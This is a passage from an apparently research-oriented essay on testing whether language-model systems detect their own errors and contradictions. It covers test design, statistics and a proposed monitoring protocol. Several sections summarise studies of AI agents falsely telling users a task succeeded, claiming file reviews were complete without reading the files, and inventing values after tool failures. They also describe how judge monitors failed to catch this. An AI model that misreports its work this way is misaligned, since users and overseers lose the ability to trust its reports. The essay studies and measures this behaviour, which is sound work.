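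The experimenter should vary distance and subtlety separately. Distance is the amount of text or number of turns between the conflicting statements. Subtlety includes how many statements it takes to produce the conflict (two, or three as in the example with the points) and how many steps of inference connect them. If the subtle contradictions are also the distant ones, a drop in performance could come from either distance or subtlety. Islam and colleagues planned to vary the number of irrelevant rules around the contradiction, but because of a stopping rule, only two models went beyond the first level, and both were already failing there.

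The test also depends on whether the statements come from supplied text or from the system itself. An experimenter can easily plant a contradiction in supplied text. To test the system on its own statements, the experimenter can ask linked questions in separate turns, use a solver to sort the answers into contradictory and consistent sets, and then have the system review each set. The system made these contradictions itself, but the consistent sets are imperfect controls because a system probably contradicts itself more on hard questions. In a second condition, the experimenter can edit one earlier answer in the record to create a contradiction. The unedited record is then an exact control, but the system didn't write the edited answer. Showing the same records to another model would show whether the system has any advantage in reviewing its own answers. With an ensemble, the experimenter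 can also take three claims that can't all be true and give one to each of three members, which tests whether the system combines the claims before checking them.

In half of the trials, testers should ask the system directly whether any statements conflict. In the other half, they should give it an ordinary task that depends on the statements, such as writing a summary, and record whether it mentions the conflict unprompted. A system that finds contradictions only when someone asks about them will miss most of those that arise in ordinary use.

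The hit rate is the share of contradictory items that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of consistent controls that it flags. Because a flag has only two levels, its AUROC depends only on the difference between these rates. With a hit rate of 99%, the AUROC is 0.99 if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but 0.5 if the false-alarm rate is also 99%. False alarms matter even more when contradictions are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents contain a contradiction and the system has a hit rate of 90%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flags 18 contradictory documents and 98 consistent ones, so about 16% of its warnings are correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises that share to about 65%.

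Three distances, three levels of subtlety and two sources make 18 combinations. Using 50 contradictory items and 50 controls for each would require 1,800 items. A hit rate of 80% would then have a margin of about ±11 percentage points in each combination and ±3 overall. These margins assume that the items are independent, which different questions about the same contradictory map would not be.

The system should also identify which statements conflict. The experimenter can compare its answer with the solver's core and report the share of contradictory items in which the system both flags the conflict and locates it correctly. In a set of 20 statements with one conflicting pair, a random guess at the pair has a 1 in 190 chance of being right, so locating it correctly is good evidence that the system detected the conflict. Controls are still necessary because a system can locate every real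 conflict and also report conflicts in consistent text.

If the system then repairs the set, the experimenter has to check whether it kept the true claims. In the example with three points, deleting any one claim restores consistency, but if the real order is A, B, C, only deleting the third leaves two true claims. The system by Salla and colleagues favors repairs that keep earlier answers, so an early mistake can cause it to discard a correct later answer. Lin and colleagues look for an order that fits most of the model's comparisons, which recovers the true order when few comparisons are wrong but not when most are.

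With the answer key, the experimenter can separately count repairs that keep the true claims, repairs that remove a true claim and repairs that leave the conflict in place. Withdrawing both sides of a conflict should have its own count, since it is the cautious choice when the system can't tell which is true. For a conflict between two claims, choosing one at random would keep the true one half the time. The experimenter should put the true claim first in half of the items to rule out a preference for the first or last statement.

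## Evidence from long tasks and systems in use

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a booking system and reading what they return. Suppose that each step has a 98% chance of being right and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting through 50 steps is then

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The agent would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 98% confidence at every step, yet it would fail almost two tasks in three. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes fail less often. But steps also depend on each other. If an agent misreads a bug report at the start, each later edit may be a sensible response to the wrong problem, and a monitor that checks one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

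Long tasks also yield few correctness labels. Often only the final state shows whether the agent succeeded, so 100 tasks of 50 steps provide 100 labels, not 5,000. Much of the text an agent works from is tool output and its own earlier writing, which may look nothing like the questions the designers used to tune the monitor.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects, on average 107 lines across four files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished change. It could read files but not run tests. In a variant of the final review, the prompt told it to look for bugs first. These are the actual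 success rates and the mean estimates, in percent:

| Model | Actual | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

All three models were far too optimistic before and after the work. Their estimates fell during the work, but the drop barely distinguished eventual successes from eventual failures, whose average estimates stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's estimates dropped slightly more on the tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

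The AUROCs of these estimates lie between 0.49 and 0.64. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the margins of error are roughly ±0.12. They are too wide to establish the pattern Kaddour and colleagues point to, in which estimates made before the work separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review of the finished change does.

Having the models look for bugs before estimating improved calibration, mostly by lowering every estimate. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on good changes and 12 on bad ones, so the search did not help distinguish them. A monitor that ignored the task and always reported the model's actual success rate would have a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The estimates made before or after the work, including combinations of the two, did worse, with best scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Agreement between the models was not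 a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs, and estimate their own chance of success after every tool call. All were overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models worked, but only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, then slowly gained it on those they went on to fail. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, estimates made after submitting an answer had a significantly higher AUROC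 than those made after the first tool call. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether confidence rises or falls during a task. They used different models, tasks and assessors. During the task, Kaddour and colleagues prompted an observer to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion, which may have made the observer more doubtful.

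In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their estimates. Each model received nine offers of coding work in a row, which paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure, and it saw the results of the offers it accepted. It was able to solve half of the tasks. If a model accepts a share $H$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $F$ of those it can't, its expected profit per offer is

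$$\frac{H-F}{2}$$

which is zero for a model that accepts everything. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. Its estimates had contained useful information from the start, but it had been accepting too much to benefit. The models' choices were roughly what their stated chances of success would justify, which is good evidence that the choices followed the estimates, although the researchers inferred each model's appetite for risk from the same choices. The decisions were poor because the estimates were too high.

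Training can improve such estimates, at least for a small model in simulated environments. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 7B agent with a proper scoring rule that compared its confidence at each step with the final outcome. On recorded attempts in three environments, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The tenth of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step, so the average success rate must have been below about 23%. A baseline that uses only the step count would be a useful comparison, because longer attempts are more likely to fail and also contribute more steps to the test.

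### Claims of success that the record contradicts

Agents usually tell users that a task is done without giving a probability that it is. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families, in which a database shows whether the agent did what the customer needed. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the action had gone through. If every successful conversation also ended with such a claim, about 7% of the claims were false.

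False claims made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Because only one domain allowed such checks, these results can't show that checking caused the difference.

Advani also tested outside monitors. Five judge models read the conversations under various prompts, and none scored an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones. They apparently took confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. But classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, one of them scored about 0.8.

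The paper's headline comparison overstates the classifier's advantage. When each monitor flagged a tenth of the conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The share of false successes in a test set equals the flag rate times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of false successes found:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.72} \approx 0.07 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.13} \approx 0.45$$

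The classifier was therefore tested on a set with about 7% false successes, and the judge on a set with about 45%. On the judge's set, even a perfect monitor that flagged a tenth of the conversations could find only 22% of the false successes. The classifier is still clearly better, because half of its flags were correct, compared with 7% expected by chance, while 58% of the judge's flags were correct, compared with 45% expected by chance.

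Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked whether agents had done the work they reported, regardless of its quality. They asked coding agents to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, carried out 1,140 reviews. In 67.9% of them, the agent had read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. The agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

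The evidence against these claims was already in the agent's context, so the agent also failed to notice or report a contradiction. A short program that compares the tool calls with the list of files would catch the contradiction without any uncertainty score. In a separate experiment, requiring six models to delegate parts of the work to subagents led to more complete reviews. However, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap.

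The researchers designed the scenarios to make thorough review demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work. They also stress that reviews with a false claim of completeness missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as reviews that touched every file. Unread files probably explain most of this difference. Incomplete reviews that disclosed the gap missed even more of the defects, 77% compared with 58% for those with a false claim.

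Agents may report a failure more honestly when it appears explicitly in the record. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents report a tool's failure when they are told about it, and invent values largely when they would have to infer it. A file that nobody opened leaves no error message, which may partly explain the false claims of complete reviews.

Tests with impossible tasks need care, though. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that a task required and found that agents often carried on, sometimes to a correct result. The researchers checked 100 such cases by hand, and in 91 of them the agent had written the final answer without calling any required tool. It may have memorised the answer from a public dataset, which would mean the task was possible without the tools.

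### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish self-reported test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its GPT-5.6 card. Smyth and colleagues report these categories but not the rates. In their own experiment, 59% to 83% of incomplete reviews by the Claude 5 models were misleading, as were 90% to 96% of those by the GPT-5.6 models.

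Labels in system cards can mislead readers looking for evidence about self-monitoring. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better "calibration", but the term refers to how the model engages with potentially harmful requests, not to its confidence in an answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure, but this ranking doesn't show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The net score in the Opus 4.6 card, described earlier, is easier to interpret because the penalty for a wrong answer is known.

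Results also depend on the conditions of a test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives the model's highest scores from any effort setting, so a user who chooses another setting may get a worse result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the model's card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Even within one setting, a developer who sees no false claims in 300 independent tests can conclude only that the rate of false claims is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

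A self-reported calibration figure would be much more useful if the card gave the question set, the model's accuracy on it, how the developer obtained the model's confidence, and how answers were marked. For abstention, readers also need the share of correct answers that the model withheld.

### Whether warnings improve people's decisions

An accurate monitor helps only if someone responds sensibly to its warnings. A limited search found no field study in medicine, law or customer service that tested whether uncertainty flags improve people's decisions, though one may well exist, particularly in the medical literature. *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* (DeBonis, 2026) reports on work with a critical-care pharmacist and concludes that interventions can make language models better at expressing uncertainty, but this doesn't show whether clinicians then make better decisions.

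The experiments on users outside these fields are not very encouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations within an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, and they said they relied on the AI more. This is a serious problem for a warning system, which is partly meant to make people check. Marking relations and marking the whole answer did each lower people's confidence in their own final answers.

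In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (5.5 to 5.7). Those decisions may have been easier, and greater confidence does not mean better decisions. Liu and colleagues cite findings that better expression of confidence improves users' perception of a model's accuracy, which would be harmful if perceived accuracy rose more than actual accuracy.

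### Alarm rates in use

Observation in use can show how a monitor behaves on real inputs, including how often it raises an alarm. As with rare contradictions, most alarms can be false when errors are rare, and errors are usually rarer in use than on a test set chosen to be difficult. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are wrong, and the monitor catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 answers:

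| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms are correct, or about 14%. On a benchmark where 30% of the answers are wrong, 77% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, although its AUROC would be 0.85 in both settings. The monitor can still be useful at 14%. The error rate is about 0.45% among the answers it lets through, compared with 2% among all answers, and that might satisfy a company that can review 11% of its answers. But a person who finds that six out of seven alarms are false may stop reading them.

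The numbers in the table are harder to obtain from a working system, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone checks. Reviewers tend to check the flagged answers, which shows how many alarms are correct but not how many errors the monitor missed. To estimate the missed errors, the company has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers, where errors are rare. A sample of 500 would contain about two errors on average and none about one time in ten. If it contained two, the monitor's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 97%.

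Records of known problems have a similar weakness. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes found. This is a share of the detected episodes, not of the sessions, and it depends on which kinds of problems the analysis was good at finding.

Users also change the data by reacting to the flags. If they double-check flagged answers and trust the rest, they will find more of the errors among the flagged answers, and the monitor will appear to miss fewer errors than it does. They may also rephrase a question after a warning, so nobody learns whether the first answer was right. Running the monitor for a while without showing users the flags avoids both problems, but it can't show whether the warnings help. To test that, the company has to show the flags to some users and hide them from others at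 random. Simply comparing flagged answers with unflagged ones would mostly compare hard questions with easy ones.

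## A study design and the results that would count

A benchmark can be carefully built and still measure something other than what its name promises. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Some 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.)

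"Self-monitoring" could easily become another such name. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately, which the five claims allow. They also recommend saying what does not count as the ability. For example, recognising that a subject is hard does not count as self-monitoring.

The protocol below tests a hypothetical monitor made of five models from different developers. One of them, the lead model, writes the answer that the user would see. All five, including the lead model, then answer the question twice without seeing each other's answers, and the monitor turns these ten answers into an uncertainty score. The system abstains if the score is above a threshold. The lead model's answer doesn't depend on the monitor, so every rival method can rate the same answers.

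### Predictions and versions fixed in advance

The experimenters post a dated plan in a public registry before they collect any test data. Registering the plan only helps if its predictions could fail. Cacioli registered the prediction that no single model would dominate all six domains of his test battery. If 20 models differed only by luck, one of them would come first in all six domains about once in 3.2 million attempts, so the prediction was almost certain to come true.

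A registered prediction should state the measure, the baselines, the smallest difference that matters and the result that would count against the claim. For the fourth claim, it might read: "On topics absent from tuning, the five-model score will have a higher AUROC than each registered baseline when each method uses ten additional answers. If the data rule out a gain of 0.03 over any baseline, we will count this against the claim."

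The plan also records the exact version of each model, the prompts, the effort setting, the sampling temperature and the dates of the runs. Web search is off in every run. Developers can change or withdraw a hosted model, so at least some members should have open weights that others can archive. Testing the second claim requires fine-tuning, so the experimenters must be able to fine-tune every member they include in that test.

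Lowering the temperature to reduce noise would be a mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a true-or-false example in which a temperature of zero removes the randomness of individual answers but triples the smallest variance that resampling could achieve. A temperature of zero would also make a model's repeated answers nearly identical, so there would be little variation to score for consistency.

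### Data for tuning, thresholds and testing

The experimenters need three separate sets of questions. They use about 1,000 for tuning, which includes choosing the lead model, the prompts and the similarity measure. They use another 1,000 to set the threshold, for example so that the system withholds a fifth of its answers. They use the third set, the test questions, only after everything else is final.

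Each topic belongs to only one set. If a question about sotorasib were in the tuning set and one about adagrasib, another drug that targets KRAS G12C, were in the test set, the monitor could succeed by using what it learned from the first question. All rewordings of a question also have to stay in the same set. A threshold set on one group of topics may withhold more or less than a fifth of the answers on another, and the study should report the actual share, since users will also apply the threshold to new topics.

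The test has four parts:

- **Checkable questions.** The main part has 4,500 questions with short, verifiable answers. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easily available. Drawing subjects at random from a reference list, such as all approved drugs, would be more representative. At least a third of the questions should be new, so that the experimenters can compare results on new and published questions for signs of contamination.
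- **Consistently wrong items.** These come from the same 4,500 questions. The experimenters draw ten further answers from the lead model, used only for selection, and keep the questions on which all ten agree in meaning with the answer under test. If the lead model is wrong on 30% of the questions and 30% of its errors are consistent, this yields about 400 confident errors.
- **Unanswerable questions.** There are 500 questions with a missing detail, each paired with a version that includes it. The system should abstain or ask for clarification more often on the incomplete version.
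- **Planted contradictions.** This part uses the design described earlier, with 900 contradictory items and 900 matched controls.

To test whether the score depends on a model's own state, the experimenters also run the earlier experiment with invented facts about fictional drugs, teaching each member a different random half of the 1,000 facts. The test uses each member's score before the monitor pools the scores.

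### Baselines and removals

The baselines should include the lead model's stated confidence, the consistency of ten of its answers to the same question, the same pipeline built from copies of one model, and a single stronger model. An outside predictor that sees only the question shows how much of the result comes from recognising hard questions. Every method gets the same marked questions for tuning, and the methods that sample several answers get the same number of tokens.

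The experimenters then remove one component at a time: each model, the comparison by meaning, the pooling weights and any self-reported conflict score. Most of these removals require no new answers, because the experimenters can recompute the score from stored ones. When they remove a model, however, the remaining models should supply two extra answers to replace its two, or the test will also measure the effect of a smaller sample.

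Removing components one at a time can make useful ones look unnecessary. Suppose two members can correctly answer the same obscure questions. Removing either one changes little because the other still flags the lead model's mistakes, but removing both would make the monitor much worse. The study should therefore also test each component alone, and use the tuning data to find similar members and remove them together.

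### How many questions

Suppose the lead model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and a monitor has an AUROC of 0.70. The Hanley–McNeil formula introduced earlier gives

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 299 \times 0.0485 + 699 \times 0.0865}{700 \times 300}} \approx 0.019$$

The 95% margin is therefore about ±0.037, which is larger than a gain of 0.03. Comparing two monitors adds the second one's sampling error. If their AUROCs have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the two estimates have correlation $r$, then

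$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}$$

The correlation is zero if the monitors rate different questions. If they rate the same answers, an unusually easy set of errors helps both monitors, and part of the sampling error cancels. For a true difference between 0.70 and 0.73, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation between the two estimates | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting it with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
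|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different questions) | 0.026 | 21% | 6,100 for each monitor |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 36% | 3,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 72% | 1,200 |

The correlation is unknown before the study, but the tuning data can provide an estimate. A five-model score and a single-model score use quite different information, so 0.5 is a safer guess than 0.8. The correction for testing five claims, described below, raises the number of questions needed from 3,000 to about 4,500, so the test set is that size.

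These numbers are higher than the usual advice. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference in accuracy between two models, under assumptions he considers reasonable. Every question helps to estimate accuracy, but the precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the number of errors. If the lead model were right 90% of the time, the comparison would need nearly 12,000 questions. Harder topics would reduce that number, but the experimenters have to use the tuning data to choose them. Adding test questions because the lead model got them wrong would bias the result.

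### Error bars for related questions

Questions that share a passage, a source or an original wording carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. At that ratio, the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

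The remedy is to resample whole families of related questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases. For the difference between two monitors, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw question families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Keep every question in a drawn family, with its answers and scores from every run.
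3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 99% of the differences.

Every resample includes both monitors, so the interval reflects their correlation. For simpler measures such as accuracy, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs paired and clustered comparisons and corrects for multiple tests.

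Resampling gives intervals that are too narrow on small question sets, according to simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). Standard 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. For a simple share, such as a false-alarm rate, the paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that remains sensible near 0% and 100%. If a system raises no false alarms on 50 controls, the standard interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. This matters for the planted contradictions, because each combination of distance, subtlety and source has only 50 controls.

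### Runs, judges and many comparisons

The experimenters should run the whole test three times, including the lead model's answers. Miller works through an example in which the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread. Averaging $K$ answers to each question multiplies the variance of the mean score by

$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

Sampling three answers per question reduces the variance by 44%, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The reduction for an AUROC will differ, but it is limited for the same reason.

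Judge models add variation that more questions do not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out variation from the choice of judge and prompt. Including it would make confidence intervals about 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide. The resampling procedure can include variation between judges by also drawing the judges at random in each round and using their majority vote as the label. The effect on a difference between monitors is probably smaller, since both use the same labels, but experimenters should measure it.

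Error rates need a further correction. If a judge accepts a share $q_1$ of right answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, and marks a share $p$ of all answers as right, a standard estimate of the true accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.95$, $q_0 = 0.90$ and $p = 0.90$, the accuracy is about 94%, so the real error rate is about 6%, while the judge's labels give 10%. A human-marked sample supplies estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$, and the interval has to include the uncertainty in them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that many corrected judge labels can give a more precise estimate than a small number of human labels, particularly when the judge is accurate. The human-marked sample should include both released and withheld answers, because the judge may be less reliable on one group.

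A study this large is also likely to produce some false discoveries. If the experimenters made 40 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real differences existed, they would have an 87% chance of at least one false discovery. The protocol therefore has one main test per claim. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of claims, which is five, so each claim gets a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. Results for single topics or models are exploratory. The requirement to beat every baseline needs no additional correction, because a lucky pass is less likely when several comparisons must all succeed.

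Two checks on the analysis are worth running. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which have a known effect. The null test in this study could compare the consistency of two separate sets of ten answers from the lead model, which should differ only by chance. For a positive control, the experimenters could leak just enough of the answer key into a copy of the score to raise its AUROC by 0.03, then check that the analysis usually detects the gain.

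They should also read a random sample of missed errors and false alarms, as Bean and colleagues recommend. If most false alarms are long answers or answers in an unexpected format, the monitor is partly reacting to something other than its own mistakes.

### Results for and against each claim

The intervals in this table are 99% intervals, and all the numerical thresholds are proposals.

| Claim | Decisive test | Supports the claim | Counts against it | Settles nothing |
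|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score tracks errors | AUROC within each topic, averaged over topics absent from tuning | Interval above 0.60 | Interval below 0.60 | A high AUROC on pooled easy and hard topics |
| 2. The score draws on the model's own state | Each member learns a random half of the invented facts | Lower uncertainty on learned facts, with an AUROC interval above 0.5 | Members learned the facts, but the interval contains 0.5 and stays below 0.60 | Members failed to learn the facts, or an outside predictor does equally well on ordinary questions |
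| 3. The system acts on the score | Run the system with its real scores, then with the same scores shuffled among the questions | Real scores lower the error rate among released answers, with the interval above zero | The interval rules out a reduction of 3 percentage points, although the scores would have allowed about 6 | Scores no better than chance, which could not help even if the system followed them |
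| 4. Several models add something | Compare the ensemble with every baseline on the same answers at a matched budget | A gain over each baseline, with every interval above zero | The interval for at least one baseline rules out a gain of 0.03 | An interval that contains both zero and 0.03, or a gain from extra samples |
| 5. The system notices contradictions | Hit rate on planted contradictions minus false-alarm rate on controls | Interval above 20 percentage points | Interval below 20 percentage points | A high hit rate without controls |

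The threshold of 0.60 for the first claim is based on what a user would notice. If the scores follow the bell-curve model used earlier, a monitor with that AUROC catches 18% of wrong answers while flagging 10% of right ones, whereas flagging answers at random at the same rate would catch 10%. A monitor with a true AUROC of 0.57 still tracks errors slightly, so a result against the claim means the tracking is too weak to be useful. A difference of 20 points between hits and false alarms also corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, so the fifth claim has the same standard as the first.

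Under the same statistical model, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73 raises the share of errors caught from 29% to 34%, again with 10% of right answers flagged. A smaller gain would rarely justify running four more language models. Someone who already pays for all five might reasonably accept a smaller minimum gain, if they set it before seeing the results.

For the third claim, suppose the lead model is wrong on 30% of the questions and the system withholds a fifth of its answers. If the system uses a score with an AUROC of 0.70 to choose which answers to withhold, the error rate among the released answers drops to about 24%. The threshold of three percentage points is half of that reduction, and it should scale with the reduction if the score turns out to be better or worse.

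If an interval lies entirely above zero but below the smallest effect that matters, the effect is real but too small, and the registered plan should count that result against the third or fourth claim. Failing to find a difference is a separate outcome, because with 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the study would miss a true gain of 0.03 nearly two times in three.

The study should report the AUROC for confident errors next to the main result for the first and fourth claims. With 400 confident errors and about 2,500 consistently right answers, the 99% margin of error is about ±0.04 near chance. If the overall AUROC is 0.75 but the AUROC for confident errors is 0.51, the monitor tracks only the errors that vary from sample to sample, and the paper's abstract should include this limitation.

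### Whether tests can show "true" self-detection

A critic could accept all five results and still deny that the system detects its own errors, because a mechanism that does no monitoring could produce any finite set of behaviours. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in 1981, imagining a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table. A monitor could likewise pass a public benchmark by storing a list of the questions the group's models get wrong.

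The five claims can be tested without a general answer to this question. Each one compares the system with a named rival, or with itself after the experimenters make a change, and the comparison can fail. A stored list can't help with the invented facts, because a random draw assigns them to members after the designers have built the monitor. That experiment also goes beyond a behavioural test, since it changes what the model has learned and checks whether the score changes accordingly.

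Passing the test rules out only the alternative explanations that the experimenters thought of. Someone may later propose a simpler explanation that none of the controls covers, which would require a new control, but the earlier result would still hold against the explanations already tested. It seems better to report which explanations the result ruled out, and on which questions, than to write that the system "truly" monitors itself.

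Psychologists face the same difficulty with abilities they can't observe directly, so they look for patterns across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their criteria to language models. Different tests of one ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If self-monitoring were a single ability, then among equally accurate systems, those that track errors well should also tend to notice contradictions.

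A single five-model monitor can't show whether the five test results correlate across systems, because it provides only one result per test. Cacioli calculates that his 20 models gave only a 62% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. An 80% chance would require about 29 systems for a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Until someone tests that many, adding the five results into one self-monitoring score would assume a correlation that nobody has shown.

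### Submitting and releasing the study

A study like this can be publishable even if its result is unfavourable. NeurIPS (2026), one of the leading machine-learning conferences, renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks track the Evaluations & Datasets track this year and now treats evaluation as a scientific subject of its own. Submissions do not have to beat a baseline, and negative results are welcome. Under the track's guidelines, reviewers consider whether a negative result is "deep and carefully controlled", which is a good reason to include the null test and the positive control.

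The 2026 deadline was in May, so a new study would have to follow next year's rules, which may differ. This year's call from NeurIPS asks authors to state which claims their contribution supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. Every paper also needs a 16-item checklist, and NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. The protocol covers the items as follows:

| Checklist items | What the protocol supplies |
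|---|---|
| Claims, limitations | The registered predictions, the table of results, and the models and topics covered |
| Theory and proofs | Not applicable, unless the paper proves a new result |
| Reproducibility, data and code, experimental settings | Model versions, prompts, splits by topic, stored answers and scripts |
| Statistical significance | Intervals that cover the choice of questions, runs and judges |
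| Computing resources | Tokens and computing time for every method, including pilot and failed runs |
| Code of ethics, broader impacts, safeguards | The harm done when a wrong answer passes without a warning, and any restrictions on release |
| Licences, new assets | Terms of reused question sets, and documentation for new questions, invented facts and contradictions |
| Work with people, ethics approval | Annotators' instructions, pay of at least the minimum wage, and any approval required |
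| Use of language models | The members, the judges and any model that wrote test items |

Authors may answer "no" to an item if they give a good reason. The instructions also tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, so authors have little reason to hide a weak result on confident errors.

Under the checklist item on statistical significance, authors are asked to state which sources of variation their error bars include. An interval that includes only variation from the choice of questions would satisfy the checklist if they disclose this, but it would be too narrow to support a claim about other runs or judges.

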